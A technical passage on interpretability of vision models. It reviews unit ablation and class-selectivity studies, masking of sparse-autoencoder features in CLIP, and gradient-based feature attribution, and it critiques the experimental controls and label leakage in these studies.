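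Their CIFAR-10 network was also highly redundant. Its fourth hidden layer has 500 neurons, and they had to remove about the 250 most informative ones to destroy classification, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. The 100 neurons were sufficient but not necessary, so removing any one of them would have shown very little.

Amjad and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which two on/off neurons are each unrelated to the class, but the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Any statistic computed on one neuron at a time scores both at zero, although removing either would ruin the classification.

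Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report the most detailed experiment on groups in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network than AlexNet, trained on the same 365 scene classes. For each class, they measured how accurately the network told that class from all the others, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered this accuracy on training images. They then removed whole sets of units and measured the drop on separate validation images, to avoid choosing and testing units on the same images.

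| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units, about 4% of the layer, were thus necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient for telling them from other scenes. Removing the other 492 units served as a control and did much less harm to this class. The averages over all 365 classes were similar. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, whereas removing all the others reduced it by only 3.6%.

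The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in many other scenes. A unit can therefore matter for a class without being selective for it, as a tree unit would for ski resorts, forests and parks. This helps to explain why class selectivity predicts damage so poorly. Bau and colleagues assigned the labels by comparing each unit's map with objects outlined by a separate network. Units that were important to many classes matched their labels more closely than those important to one class or none. The labels are less precise than the damage figures. For the unit that best illustrates "airplane", the area shared with the outlined airplanes was only 9% of the combined area.

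### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a trained network uses, but another network might solve the same task differently. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this when they added dropout to conv5, randomly turning off its units during training. Dropout lowered the network's accuracy by only 2 points, and removing a single conv5 unit then did much less damage to the class it affected most.

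Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, controlled selectivity directly by adding it to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. For ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, the results were as follows:

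| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |
| +5 | higher than ordinary training | about 25% |

A moderate penalty on selectivity improved accuracy, and even the smallest reward tested reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Units with strong class preferences are therefore largely unnecessary for these tasks, and adding more does not help.

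The penalty could have shifted class selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. This matters for SAEs, whose features are such combinations. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations and found that, overall, the penalty had lowered their selectivity too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they could find was very similar regardless of the penalty, so class-selective combinations remained near the output even when single units were no longer class-selective.

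Ordinary training produces selective units, which is odd if networks don't need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity as ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

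Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty ($\alpha = -20$) to the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. Starting at the beginning clearly reduced accuracy, and the network never caught up while the penalty lasted. Starting after one epoch or later made little difference. They infer that selective units help the network in its first epoch and then persist without being needed. The evidence for a critical period is mixed. A network penalised for only the first four epochs recovered by epoch 20, and a penalty of $\alpha = -1$ did no visible harm even when applied from the start. A penalty strong enough to dominate the loss might also disrupt an untrained network for reasons largely unrelated to selectivity.

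Ranadive and colleagues also removed units from the fully trained network. Removing the most selective units first lowered overall accuracy less than removing units in random order in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. The smaller effect in the early and middle layers may partly reflect a smaller intervention, because a unit that fires for few classes is already inactive on most images. The test did not measure how much accuracy fell on each unit's preferred class.

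### From units to features

Later studies mostly remove groups of units and record the damage to each class. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet without labels and used a separate set of images to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They removed each group in turn and measured the change in accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a linear probe trained beforehand. The four patterns of damage were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Selectivity did predict a distinct effect here, although the researchers had chosen the units by their responses and not by the damage from removing them.

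Vision transformers give similar results. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identified connected sets of units that represent a concept. Removing them lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random units. Random units are a weak control, however, because many of them may be inactive. In *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), removing neurons until accuracy on one group of classes had halved also lowered accuracy on related groups. For example, accuracy on fish, reptiles and aquatic mammals tended to fall together. Per-class results can therefore help distinguish evidence for one class from evidence that several similar classes share.

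Researchers can apply the same design to SAE features by choosing a group of class-typical features on one set of images, removing the group, and measuring the damage to each class on another set. Later masking experiments in CLIP partly do this.

The training experiments bear less directly on SAE features. An SAE describes a trained encoder, and ablating the SAE's features tests what that encoder uses. If removing a group of stripe features makes CLIP mislabel zebras, then CLIP depends on those features, even if Leavitt and Morcos' penalty could produce another encoder that recognises zebras equally well without them.

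## Masking the features typical of a class in CLIP

Lim and colleagues applied the group design to CLIP, using features from their PatchSAE, the 49,152-feature SAE described earlier. For each ImageNet class, they found the features that fire most often on its images, then measured how well CLIP classifies with only those features kept or only those removed. Keeping or removing these features changed accuracy much more than doing the same with features chosen in other ways, and they concluded that some features carry information "critical for class discrimination". The removal results support this fairly well. The results from keeping only the class's features are harder to interpret, because the choice of features appears to depend on the correct answer.

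### How the masks work

PatchSAE reads all 197 tokens of CLIP's ViT-B/16 at the output of layer 11, so only one layer follows the edit. The experiment can therefore show which features the last layer and the classifier use, but not how the first eleven layers computed them.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training images of a class through the encoder and the SAE. A feature $s$ counts as active on token $j$ of image $i$ if its activation $h_{i,j}[s]$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which Lim and colleagues set to 0.2.
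2. Count the tokens on which each feature is active, over all the images $I_c$ of the class:

$$a_c[s] = \sum_{i \in I_c} \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big)$$

3. Take the $k$ features with the highest counts as the class's list.
4. On test images, replace the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction under a mask. An "on" mask keeps only the $k$ features on the list, and an "off" mask keeps everything else. Then run the last layer and classify zero-shot, with text vectors averaged over 80 templates.

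Choosing features on training images and measuring accuracy on other images avoids the circular analysis that weakened some earlier work on single units.

The count favours features that cover a lot of the picture. Suppose that on a typical zebra photograph a grass feature fires on 100 tokens, a stripes feature on 50 and an eye feature on 2. Grass ranks first, although it is just as common in photographs of cows. The eye feature ranks far lower however strongly it fires, because strength above the threshold doesn't affect the count. A feature that fires only on the class token can add at most one to its count per image, even though CLIP takes its final image vector from that token.

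A feature is therefore "typical" of a class in this experiment if it is frequent there, even if it is not selective for that class. A feature that fired on every token of every image would head all 1,000 lists. To separate frequency from selectivity, Lim and colleagues also tried masks made from either the $k$ most frequent features across the whole dataset or $k$ features drawn at random.

### The results on ImageNet

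| Layer 11 output | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 68.25% |
| Reconstruction with all 49,152 features | 64.82% |
| Reconstruction with no features | 0.1% |

The last figure is expected, because with every feature off, each token becomes the same constant vector, the SAE's bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. All images then produce the same output, so CLIP gives them all the same label, which is right for one image in 1,000. The result also confirms that the masks left out the reconstruction error, which would have made the tokens differ between images and probably kept accuracy above chance. The "on" condition is therefore a clean test of sufficiency in this respect.

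Between these extremes, Lim and colleagues varied $k$ from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy rose steadily as they kept more of a class's top features and fell steadily as they removed more. Masks based on the whole dataset or on random choice had little or no effect until $k$ became large.

For exact values along the "on" curve, a later repetition is useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, followed the same protocol on the same layer of CLIP with several kinds of SAE, each with 49,152 features. Their plain ReLU version, which is the closest to PatchSAE, gave these results on ImageNet:

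| Features kept per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.1% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 63.7% |

Fifty features, about 0.1% of the dictionary, preserved over half of the full reconstruction's accuracy, and ten preserved about a third. The evidence for a class is thus fairly concentrated, but a few frequent features are far from enough to reproduce CLIP's decisions.

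### The cost of the reconstruction

Replacing the original activations with the full reconstruction lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, even with no features removed. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, that is a net loss of about 1,700 correct labels. At least that many images must have changed label, and probably more, since some changes from wrong to right will have offset changes from right to wrong.

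Either the part that PatchSAE leaves out contains evidence that the last layer uses, or the last layer responds badly to activations without it. The experiment can't distinguish the two. Either way, the features account for what CLIP does on most images but not all, and the baseline for the "off" results must be 64.82%, not 68.25%. This loss of 3.4 points is small compared with the collapse to 0.1%, but large compared with the effect of one feature, because removing a single feature will rarely change overall accuracy by that much.

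The reconstruction reduced ImageNet accuracy, but the usual training statistics would not have shown this. Lim and colleagues also computed the contrastive loss, which CLIP is trained to minimise and which measures how well it matches images to their texts. This loss was slightly lower, and therefore better, with the reconstruction (1.885) than with the original activations (1.962).

The 3.4-point drop also applies only to ImageNet photographs, on which PatchSAE was trained. With Wang and colleagues' ReLU SAE, accuracy fell by a similar 3.6 points on those photographs, but it fell from 47.9% to 31.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes, and from 32.0% to 24.6% on a dataset of car models. Features learned from one kind of image leave out more of what the encoder uses on another kind. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), replacing only the final class token with an SAE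 reconstruction also usually lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

### How weak is the random comparison?

Random features are a weak control, as explained earlier, because most of them are silent on any given image. In PatchSAE, an average token activates 148.56 of the 49,152 features, or 0.3%, which gives these expected numbers:

| Random features chosen | Expected number active on a token | Chance that any is active on that token | Share of the token's active features |
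|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 95% | 2% |

A whole image has more active features than a single token, but how many more depends on how much its tokens share features. If an image used 1,000 different features, a random set of 10 would include 0.2 of them on average, and a random set of 100 would include 2. The last column also applies to the whole image. Removing 1,000 random features removes about 2% of the active ones, so accuracy unsurprisingly hardly changes. In the "on" condition, the same 1,000 features leave each token with about three active ones, chosen without regard to the image.

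The dataset-wide masks are a better comparison, because their features are active on most images. Removing these features also did little harm. CLIP's classifier picks whichever class scores highest, so a feature that contributes about equally to every class can be removed without changing the ranking. The small effect rules out the simplest objection to the class-level result, that removing any set of frequently active features would have damaged the encoder just as much. The class-level masks may still have done more damage because they changed the activations more, since Lim and colleagues matched the masks by number of features and not by the size of that change.

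### The correct label in the mask

Each class has its own mask, so the method needs a rule for choosing which mask to apply to a test image. Lim and colleagues do not state the rule explicitly, but their description strongly suggests that each image gets the mask of its true class. They write of removing "the per-class top activating latents" and of features frequent among inputs "with the same ground-truth class". Notes on the released code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *PatchSAE* page, mention an error in "data loading by class", and a program that applied one mask to all the images of a class would load them one class at a time. The alternative would be to try all 1,000 masks on every image and compare the results, but nothing in the description suggests this.

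If so, the "on" condition partly reveals the answer. Suppose one photograph shows a zebra and another shows a horse wearing a striped blanket, both in front of a paddock fence. In both photographs, a stripes feature adds 3 to the score for "zebra" and a fence feature adds 4 to the score for "horse". Stripes are on the zebra list and fences are on the horse list.

| | Zebra photograph | Horse photograph | Correct |
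|---|---|---|---|
| All features | horse (4 against 3) | horse (4 against 3) | 1 of 2 |
| "On" mask of the true class | zebra (3 against 0) | horse (4 against 0) | 2 of 2 |
| "Off" mask of the true class | horse (4 against 0) | zebra (3 against 0) | 0 of 2 |

The two photographs have identical activations, so no classifier that sees only the activations could label both correctly. Applying the "on" masks leads to correct labels for both because whoever applied them knew each photograph's label and used a different mask for each. Real images are rarely this evenly balanced, but any mask that removes evidence for a rival class has a milder form of the same effect.

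Cosine similarity can make the effect stronger because it ignores the length of the image vector. A weak stripes activation that would normally have little influence among a hundred others can determine the vector's direction once the others are removed. The constant $b_{\text{pre}}$, which remains in every token, limits this effect, as does the last layer's processing of such an unusual input.

How much the label contributes has to be measured, but on ImageNet it can't explain the whole result. If the mask alone decided the outcome, one feature per class would be enough for high accuracy, but the ReLU SAE reached only 3.1% that way. This is still 31 times the chance rate, and some of it may come from the mask.

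The missing control is to give images the mask of a wrong class. For images of class $c$ and some other class $m$, with masks $M_c$ and $M_m$, compare

$$P(\text{label} = c \mid M_c) \quad \text{with} \quad P(\text{label} = m \mid M_m)$$

If 35% of zebra photographs become "zebra" under the zebra mask and 5% of them become "horse" under the horse mask, most of the effect comes from the photographs. If 30% became "horse", most of it would come from the mask. The wrong class should be a similar one, because the features on a teapot list would be mostly inactive on a zebra, making the test too easy to pass. One could also score every class under its own mask and choose the highest score, which needs no label. Only one layer follows the SAE, so the computation would be manageable even with 1,000 classes.

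The "off" condition also uses the label, but without comparable harm. If the full reconstruction classifies an image correctly and removing the class's frequent features makes the classification wrong, the correct classification depended on those features. In the table above, accuracy drops from one in two to zero because the prediction for the horse photograph changes, and that prediction did depend on the fence feature. The remaining doubts apply to ablation in general, such as whether the last layer responds normally to activations with so much missing. These doubts grow with $k$. A token has about 149 active features, so removing the 1,000 most frequent ones for its class may remove nearly all of them, which makes the small values of $k$ the informative ones.

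The "off" condition shows that a set of features is necessary, but not whether the effect comes mainly from one feature or from ten together. The experiment also does not use the features' names, since the masks rely only on index numbers and counts. The accuracy figures would be the same if the list for "zebra" contained a feature wrongly labelled "stripes", or one with no recognisable meaning. Because the lists are based on frequency, a set that proves necessary for "zebra" may include features of the savannah as well as of the animal.

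### The same features after adaptation

Lim and colleagues built PatchSAE mainly to find out what changes when someone adapts CLIP to a new task. They studied MaPLe, an adaptation method that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few learned tokens to the early layers of both the image and text encoders. Adaptation might lead the image encoder to detect new things, or connect what it already detects to different classes.

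They used 11 datasets and split the classes of each into two halves. They trained MaPLe on a few images from each class in one half and on none from the other. For every class, they counted feature activity in both models with the same SAE and sorted the most active features into three groups: those high in both models, those that rose from low to high, and those that fell from high to low. The cut-offs came from the top 50 and top 100 features, so small shifts in rank do not count as a rise or fall.

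In nine of the 11 datasets, including Flowers102, fewer than 0.25 features per class were new, at most about 0.3 dropped out, and 10 or more stayed. The exceptions were EuroSAT (satellite images) and, to a lesser degree, DTD (textures).

| Average per class | Shared | New | Dropped | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102, trained classes | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
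| EuroSAT, trained classes | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| EuroSAT, other classes | 8.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| DTD, trained classes | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| DTD, other classes | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 53.4% | 55.6% |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by 32 points while the list of frequent features hardly changed. Lim and colleagues report that the feature counts in the two models had a correlation of 0.99 for one flower, the king protea, compared with 0.82 for a vegetation class in EuroSAT. They also repeated the masking test on both models. MaPLe was consistently more accurate than CLIP with the same number of features kept, whichever model the list came from. In some examples, the two most frequent features of a class were enough for MaPLe to get the label right, while CLIP got it wrong.

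Their explanation is that adaptation mostly remaps existing features to the right classes. The label problem affects this comparison less than it affects the "on" accuracies alone, because both models receive the same hint. The explanation also fits how MaPLe works. Its learned tokens change the text encoder, and therefore the class vectors that the classifier compares with each image, so the predicted labels could change even if the image vectors stayed the same.

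New features do seem to have mattered in EuroSAT, where the newly active features related to particular classes and the shared ones were generic, such as aerial views. But the results for classes that MaPLe had not trained on cast doubt on this. In EuroSAT, those classes also gained 2.3 features each, yet their accuracy fell by almost 7 points. In DTD, the untrained classes gained slightly more new features than the trained ones, but their accuracy rose by only 2 points, compared with 22 for the trained classes. A change in which features are active is therefore a poor guide to whether accuracy improves, and the experiment did not test whether removing the new features from MaPLe would eliminate the gain.

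The method may also understate how much adaptation changes, because PatchSAE learned its directions from unadapted CLIP. If MaPLe creates a new direction, PatchSAE can only spread it over existing features or leave it in the reconstruction error, and the counts would show little of it. Lim and colleagues partly checked this by training a second SAE on a MaPLe model adapted to ImageNet, and the masking results were similar. But adaptation had raised ImageNet accuracy on the trained classes only from 69.9% to 73.8%, so there was less change to detect than in EuroSAT or Flowers102.

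### When masked CLIP beats unmasked CLIP

Wang and colleagues reused the masking protocol to compare their own design, the Sparsemax SAE, with five existing ones. The designs differ mainly in how they decide which features stay active. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features active. A Sparsemax SAE subtracts a threshold from the feature scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining activations add up to 1. With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 and the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the first score is 2.0, the threshold rises to 1.0 and only the first feature stays active. The number of active features therefore varies with the input. It averaged 24 on ImageNet.

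On ImageNet the Sparsemax SAE reached 42.1% with 10 features per class and 59.9% with 50, well above the ReLU SAE's 22.2% and 34.9%. No mask beat unmodified CLIP there, which scored 67.3% in this set-up. On EuroSAT and DTD, some masks did:

| | EuroSAT: 10 kept | 50 kept | All kept | DTD: 10 kept | 50 kept | All kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 34.1% | **47.8%** | 32.4% | **47.0%** | **50.2%** | 44.0% |
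| BatchTopK | 35.0% | **45.3%** | 31.3% | 36.4% | **49.0%** | 41.0% |
| TopK | 25.3% | **47.0%** | 32.7% | 22.6% | **46.4%** | 35.9% |
| Gated | **39.8%** | **44.7%** | 34.6% | 21.5% | **47.2%** | 37.4% |
| JumpReLU | 33.6% | **41.0%** | 32.2% | 30.5% | 44.5% | 40.4% |
| ReLU | 32.9% | **39.8%** | 33.3% | 34.3% | 44.5% | 41.6% |

Unmodified CLIP scored 38.6% on EuroSAT and 44.8% on DTD, and bold marks results above these scores. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs outperform CLIP on both datasets with 10 and with 50 features. Their own SAE did so on DTD, but on EuroSAT it scored above CLIP with 50 features and below it with 10.

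They take the gains over CLIP as evidence that the learned features generalise, since the images in both datasets differ greatly from the natural images used in training. Accuracy on several datasets falls when all features are kept instead of 50. They attribute this to "denoising", arguing that the most frequent features of a class capture clear visual patterns that help to identify the object. Good features alone can't explain why masked CLIP beats unmasked CLIP, so the gain comes from the masking. The full reconstruction uses the same features without masking, and it scored below CLIP in every row of the table. Going from all features to 50 per class added 6.5 to 15.4 points on EuroSAT in all six designs, including the plain ReLU SAE. Even on ImageNet, the TopK SAE went from 48.0% with all features to 56.1% with 50.

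However, the masking uses the label as well as removing noise. A feature counts as noise in a zebra photograph if it is untypical of zebras, so the experimenter has to know that the photograph shows a zebra to choose the right mask. This hint should help most on a dataset like EuroSAT, which has only ten classes and on which CLIP gets most images wrong, leaving many errors for the right mask to correct.

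Denoising without labels is possible in principle. *Beyond Interpretability* reports two methods that raised accuracy without them. Amplifying the strongest SAE features by a factor of 1.5 before reconstruction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by 1.62% and 2.85% for two sizes of CLIP. Using the features to steer the original activations, instead of replacing them, raised accuracy on all three datasets tested. These results make some real benefit on EuroSAT plausible, but they don't measure how much of the 9-point gain over CLIP would remain if the mask didn't use the true class.

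Using the same mask on every image would distinguish between the two explanations. EuroSAT's ten lists of 50 contain at most 500 different features. Keeping all of them on every image would remove about 99% of the dictionary without providing information about any one image's label. Denoising would be a good explanation if accuracy still exceeded 38.6%, but if accuracy fell to the level of the full reconstruction, the improvement more likely came from the label.

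The comparison between SAE designs is fairer than the comparison with CLIP because every design gets the same kind of mask, but the mask can still leak the class label. It would leak more for a design whose features each respond to a single class, because the few features that remain point directly to that class. Sparsity also affects the result, since an SAE that uses 24 features per image keeps more of its reconstruction under a 10-feature mask than one that uses 150. High accuracy with few features may therefore reflect clearer concepts, more label leakage or a sparser code.

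Some of the baselines also need checking. Wang and colleagues report that unmodified CLIP scores 32.4% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, while Lim and colleagues measured 92.6% and 93.5% on the two halves of its classes with an encoder of the same size. Halving the number of classes makes a task easier, but not by 60 points. The EuroSAT and DTD baselines are closer to Lim and colleagues' figures, but if something in the evaluation lowered CLIP's score on Caltech101, it could have lowered the baselines on other datasets too.

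## Ranking features by their effect on one prediction

Lim and colleagues' masks ranked features by how often they fire on a class, so a grass feature could top the list for "zebra" without contributing to the label. Ranking by effect avoids this by ordering features by how much each one changes the class's score for a given image. Removing each active feature in turn and rerunning the rest of the encoder measures these effects directly. If each image activates 500 features, this takes 25 million runs for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A gradient estimates all 500 effects for an image at once.

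### Activation times gradient

Let $y$ be the output of interest, such as the cosine similarity between an image and the text "zebra", and let $z_j$ be the activation of feature $j$. The gradient $\partial y / \partial z_j$ is the rate at which $y$ changes when $z_j$ changes slightly. If that rate stayed constant, changing the activation from $z_j$ to some other value $r$ would give

$$y(r) \approx y(z_j) + (r - z_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}$$

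Ablation sets $r = 0$, so the estimated drop in $y$ is

$$R_j = z_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} \approx y(z_j) - y(0)$$

This attribution score is called activation times gradient. It is positive when the feature supports the class and negative when it works against it. Because the token is a sum of terms $z_k d_k$, the gradient for one feature is the dot product of its direction with the gradient for the whole token, $\partial y / \partial z_j = d_j \cdot \nabla_x y$. One backward pass through the later layers gives $\nabla_x y$, and each feature then requires one dot product. If a feature is active on several tokens, its total score is the sum of its scores on those tokens.

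Researchers on language models use the same approximation under the name attribution patching, usually with a value from another input in place of zero. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, adapted it to SAE features in CLIP and compared it with an older shortcut, the logit lens. The logit lens takes a feature's direction by itself, passes it through the encoder's final normalisation and projection to get a vector $u_j$, and measures how similar that is to the class's text vector:

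$$\text{LogitLens}_j(t) = \cos(u_j, t)$$

This number is the same for every image, whether the feature fires strongly, weakly or not at all. It also doesn't account for anything else in the image.

### Why a feature has no contribution of its own

Suppose an image vector has just two features, stripes along the first axis with activation 3 and grass along the second with activation 4, so that $x = (3, 4)$. The text vector for "zebra" is $t = (1, 0)$, which points along stripes. The length of $x$ is 5, so the cosine similarity is $3/5 = 0.6$. In general,

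$$y = \frac{z_1}{\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_1} = \frac{z_2^2}{\|x\|^3} = \frac{16}{125}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_2} = -\frac{z_1 z_2}{\|x\|^3} = -\frac{12}{125}$$

Multiplying by the activations gives the estimates:

| | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 4 |
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| True drop when removed | 0.6 | −0.4 |

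Removing grass leaves $(3, 0)$, which points exactly along the text vector, so the similarity rises from 0.6 to 1.0. The logit lens gives grass a score of zero because its direction is perpendicular to the text vector for "zebra". But cosine similarity depends on the direction of the whole vector, and grass turns that direction away from the text vector. The gradient estimate is nearly right for grass. For stripes, it has the right sign but is about a third too low.

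The error grows when one feature dominates, so the estimate can be worst for a feature that accounts for nearly all of the prediction. If the grass activation were 1 instead of 4, the similarity would be 0.949 and removing stripes would eliminate all of it, but activation times gradient would estimate the effect at only 0.095. This is because a small change in stripes hardly changes the direction of a vector that already points almost entirely along stripes.

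The scores also can't be read as shares of the similarity. The two estimates in the table add up to zero because doubling the whole vector leaves the cosine unchanged, so the effects of increasing all its parts in proportion must cancel. The final normalisation in CLIP has the same property. For an SAE on the class token after the last layer, the scores of all features, the SAE's bias and the reconstruction error therefore sum to zero on every image, however confident CLIP is. The true drops don't add up to 0.6 either, because each feature's effect depends on what else is in the vector.

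Dreyer and colleagues derive a formula that separates these influences. If the bias in the final normalisation is small,

$$R_j \approx s_j \,\big[\cos(u_j, t) - y \cos(u_j, v)\big]$$

where $v$ is the image vector and $s_j$ is a positive factor that grows with the feature's activation. The first term in the brackets is the logit lens. The second is a correction, which lowers the score of a feature that already points the same way as the image. For grass, $s_j$ is 0.8 and the brackets hold $0 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = -0.48$, which again gives −0.384.

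For the predicted label, however, the logit lens may be more accurate. All classes share the same image vector, so their similarities are all divided by the same length. If grass resembles none of the class names, removing it multiplies every class's similarity by 5/3 and leaves their order unchanged, so its effect of −0.4 on the similarity has no bearing on the label. If grass resembles the name of a rival class, removing it can change the label, but detecting this requires comparing the two classes. A ranking meant to explain the label should therefore use the margin between the top two classes as $y$, instead of the similarity to one of them.

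### Deletion and insertion tests on CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues checked the rankings by ablation. They trained an SAE with 30,000 features, up to 64 of them active at once, on the class token after the last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. They tested it on 50 images from each of the first 100 ImageNet classes, using the similarity between an image and the name of its correct class as the output.

In the deletion test, they set the ten highest-ranked features to zero one after another and recorded the similarity at each step. In the insertion test, they started with all features at zero and restored them in order of rank. They summarised each test by the area under the resulting curve, which on their scale is the average similarity over the steps, in hundredths. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. They ran deletion twice, once with a separate ranking for each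 image and once with a ranking averaged over each class's 50 images.

They compared six rankings:

- activation times gradient
- the logit lens
- activation times the logit lens, which is the formula above without its correction term
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten steps between zero and the actual activations, at about ten times the cost
- "energy", which is the activation multiplied by the length of the feature's direction
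- a random order of the active features

In both deletion tests, random order gave an area between 25 and 26 and the logit lens gave 20. Activation times gradient, integrated gradients and activation times the logit lens each gave about 17. In the insertion test, random order gave about 10, and every ranking that takes the class into account gave more than 20. Dreyer and colleagues report that activation times gradient did best throughout, though in their appendix they describe activation times the logit lens as comparable for deletion and often worse for insertion. So most of the improvement over the plain logit lens in deletion comes from multiplying by the activation. The correction term matters more when only a few features are present, as at the start of an insertion test.

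The random control is better than the one in the masking experiments because it draws only on active features. The energy ranking is also a useful control. The directions in this SAE all have length 1, so ranking by energy removes the features whose subtraction changes the token most. The three best rankings made changes that were no larger, but they reduced the similarity more than the energy ranking, whose area was roughly 19 to 21. The size of the changes therefore doesn't explain their greater effect.

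In this CLIP model and a larger one, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the class or even worked against it, as grass does in the example, so a strongly active feature is not necessarily important. When Dreyer and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 random images instead of images of the class, all the rankings that depend on the images became much worse, and the plain logit lens did best. A feature's effect on "zebra" therefore has to be measured on images where it could plausibly support that label.

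The design limits what can be concluded from these results about classification in two ways. The tests measured similarity to the correct class rather than the predicted label, so some of the drops may have affected all classes alike. The comparison also left out the obvious benchmark, which is to remove each of the 64 active features separately and rank them by the exact effect. Only a normalisation and a projection follow this SAE, so the exact calculation would take little compute. It would also show how much of the remaining error comes from the gradient approximation and how much from ranking features one at a time when their effects interact.

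*Beyond* checking the rankings, the scores can help to find mistakes.

Dreyer and colleagues took images that CLIP ViT-B/16 matched strongly to a wrong class and flagged every feature whose score was more than three standard deviations above its usual value for that class. They inspected these features by hand and counted 232 failure cases. Of these, 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, 57 came from misleading correlations, and 21 came from printed text in the image. A flagged feature probably caused the mistake, but confirming this requires removing or changing the feature, as the researchers did for reddish colouring in a melanoma classifier.

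### Strong features are easier to interpret

A feature-based explanation also requires that people can understand the top-ranked features. Dreyer and colleagues measured this with a clarity score, the visual similarity among the images that activate a feature most. Of the SAE's 30,000 features, they kept the 17,455 that fired at least 20 times. Most of these had low clarity. However, clarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly a feature activated on its top 20 images, so features that fire more strongly tend to be clearer.

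This is encouraging for rankings by effect, because the score is proportional to the activation. But the correlation is with activation, and the energy ranking shows that some strong features contribute little to the class. The many unclear features could also matter jointly even if each has a small score. If removing each of five clear features lowers the similarity by 0.02, and removing each of forty unclear ones lowers it by 0.004, the unclear group has the larger total effect (0.16 against 0.10, if the effects add up), though none of its members would rank near the top.

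### When the classifier is linear

With a linear probe, the problem of normalisation disappears. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and used linear probes on the same layer to see which features different tasks draw on. Let $A$ be the matrix of activations, with one row per token, $Z$ the feature activations, $D$ the dictionary and $W$ the probe's weights. If the reconstruction is good, $A \approx ZD$, and the probe's output is

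$$Y = A W^\top \approx Z D W^\top = Z W', \qquad W' = D W^\top$$

Each entry of $W'$ says how much one unit of a feature adds to one class's score. Removing feature $j$ lowers the score of class $c$ by exactly $z_j W'_{jc}$, which is also its activation times its gradient. Averaging over the data gives the importance

$$\mathbb{E}(Z)\,W'$$

Fel and colleagues cite a theorem that this is the best possible importance measure under standard faithfulness criteria, including deletion and insertion tests. This holds because, in a linear model, the effect of removing several features is the sum of their separate effects. Removing the $k$ features with the largest effects therefore causes the largest drop for every $k$, so no other order gives a steeper deletion curve or a faster recovery in insertion.

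The theorem applies to the probe's scores as computed from the features. Fel and colleagues' SAE recovers over 88% of the variance, and $W'$ omits anything the probe uses from the rest. The importance measure also depends on replacing features with zero. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on every image and a weight of 3 for "zebra". Its importance is 6, but it also adds 6 to the zebra score of a teapot, so it doesn't help to tell zebras from teapots. Replacing it with its mean would change nothing. Some of the features found to matter for classification are unexpected, including "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere except on the object.

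Zero-shot CLIP is nearly linear in the same way when the SAE reads the last layer and only the top-scoring class matters. The cosine and the final normalisation divide by lengths that are the same for every class, so the sign of the margin between two classes depends, apart from a small bias, on a sum of one term per feature. A feature's exact effect on the label can therefore be computed without gradients.

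### When more layers follow

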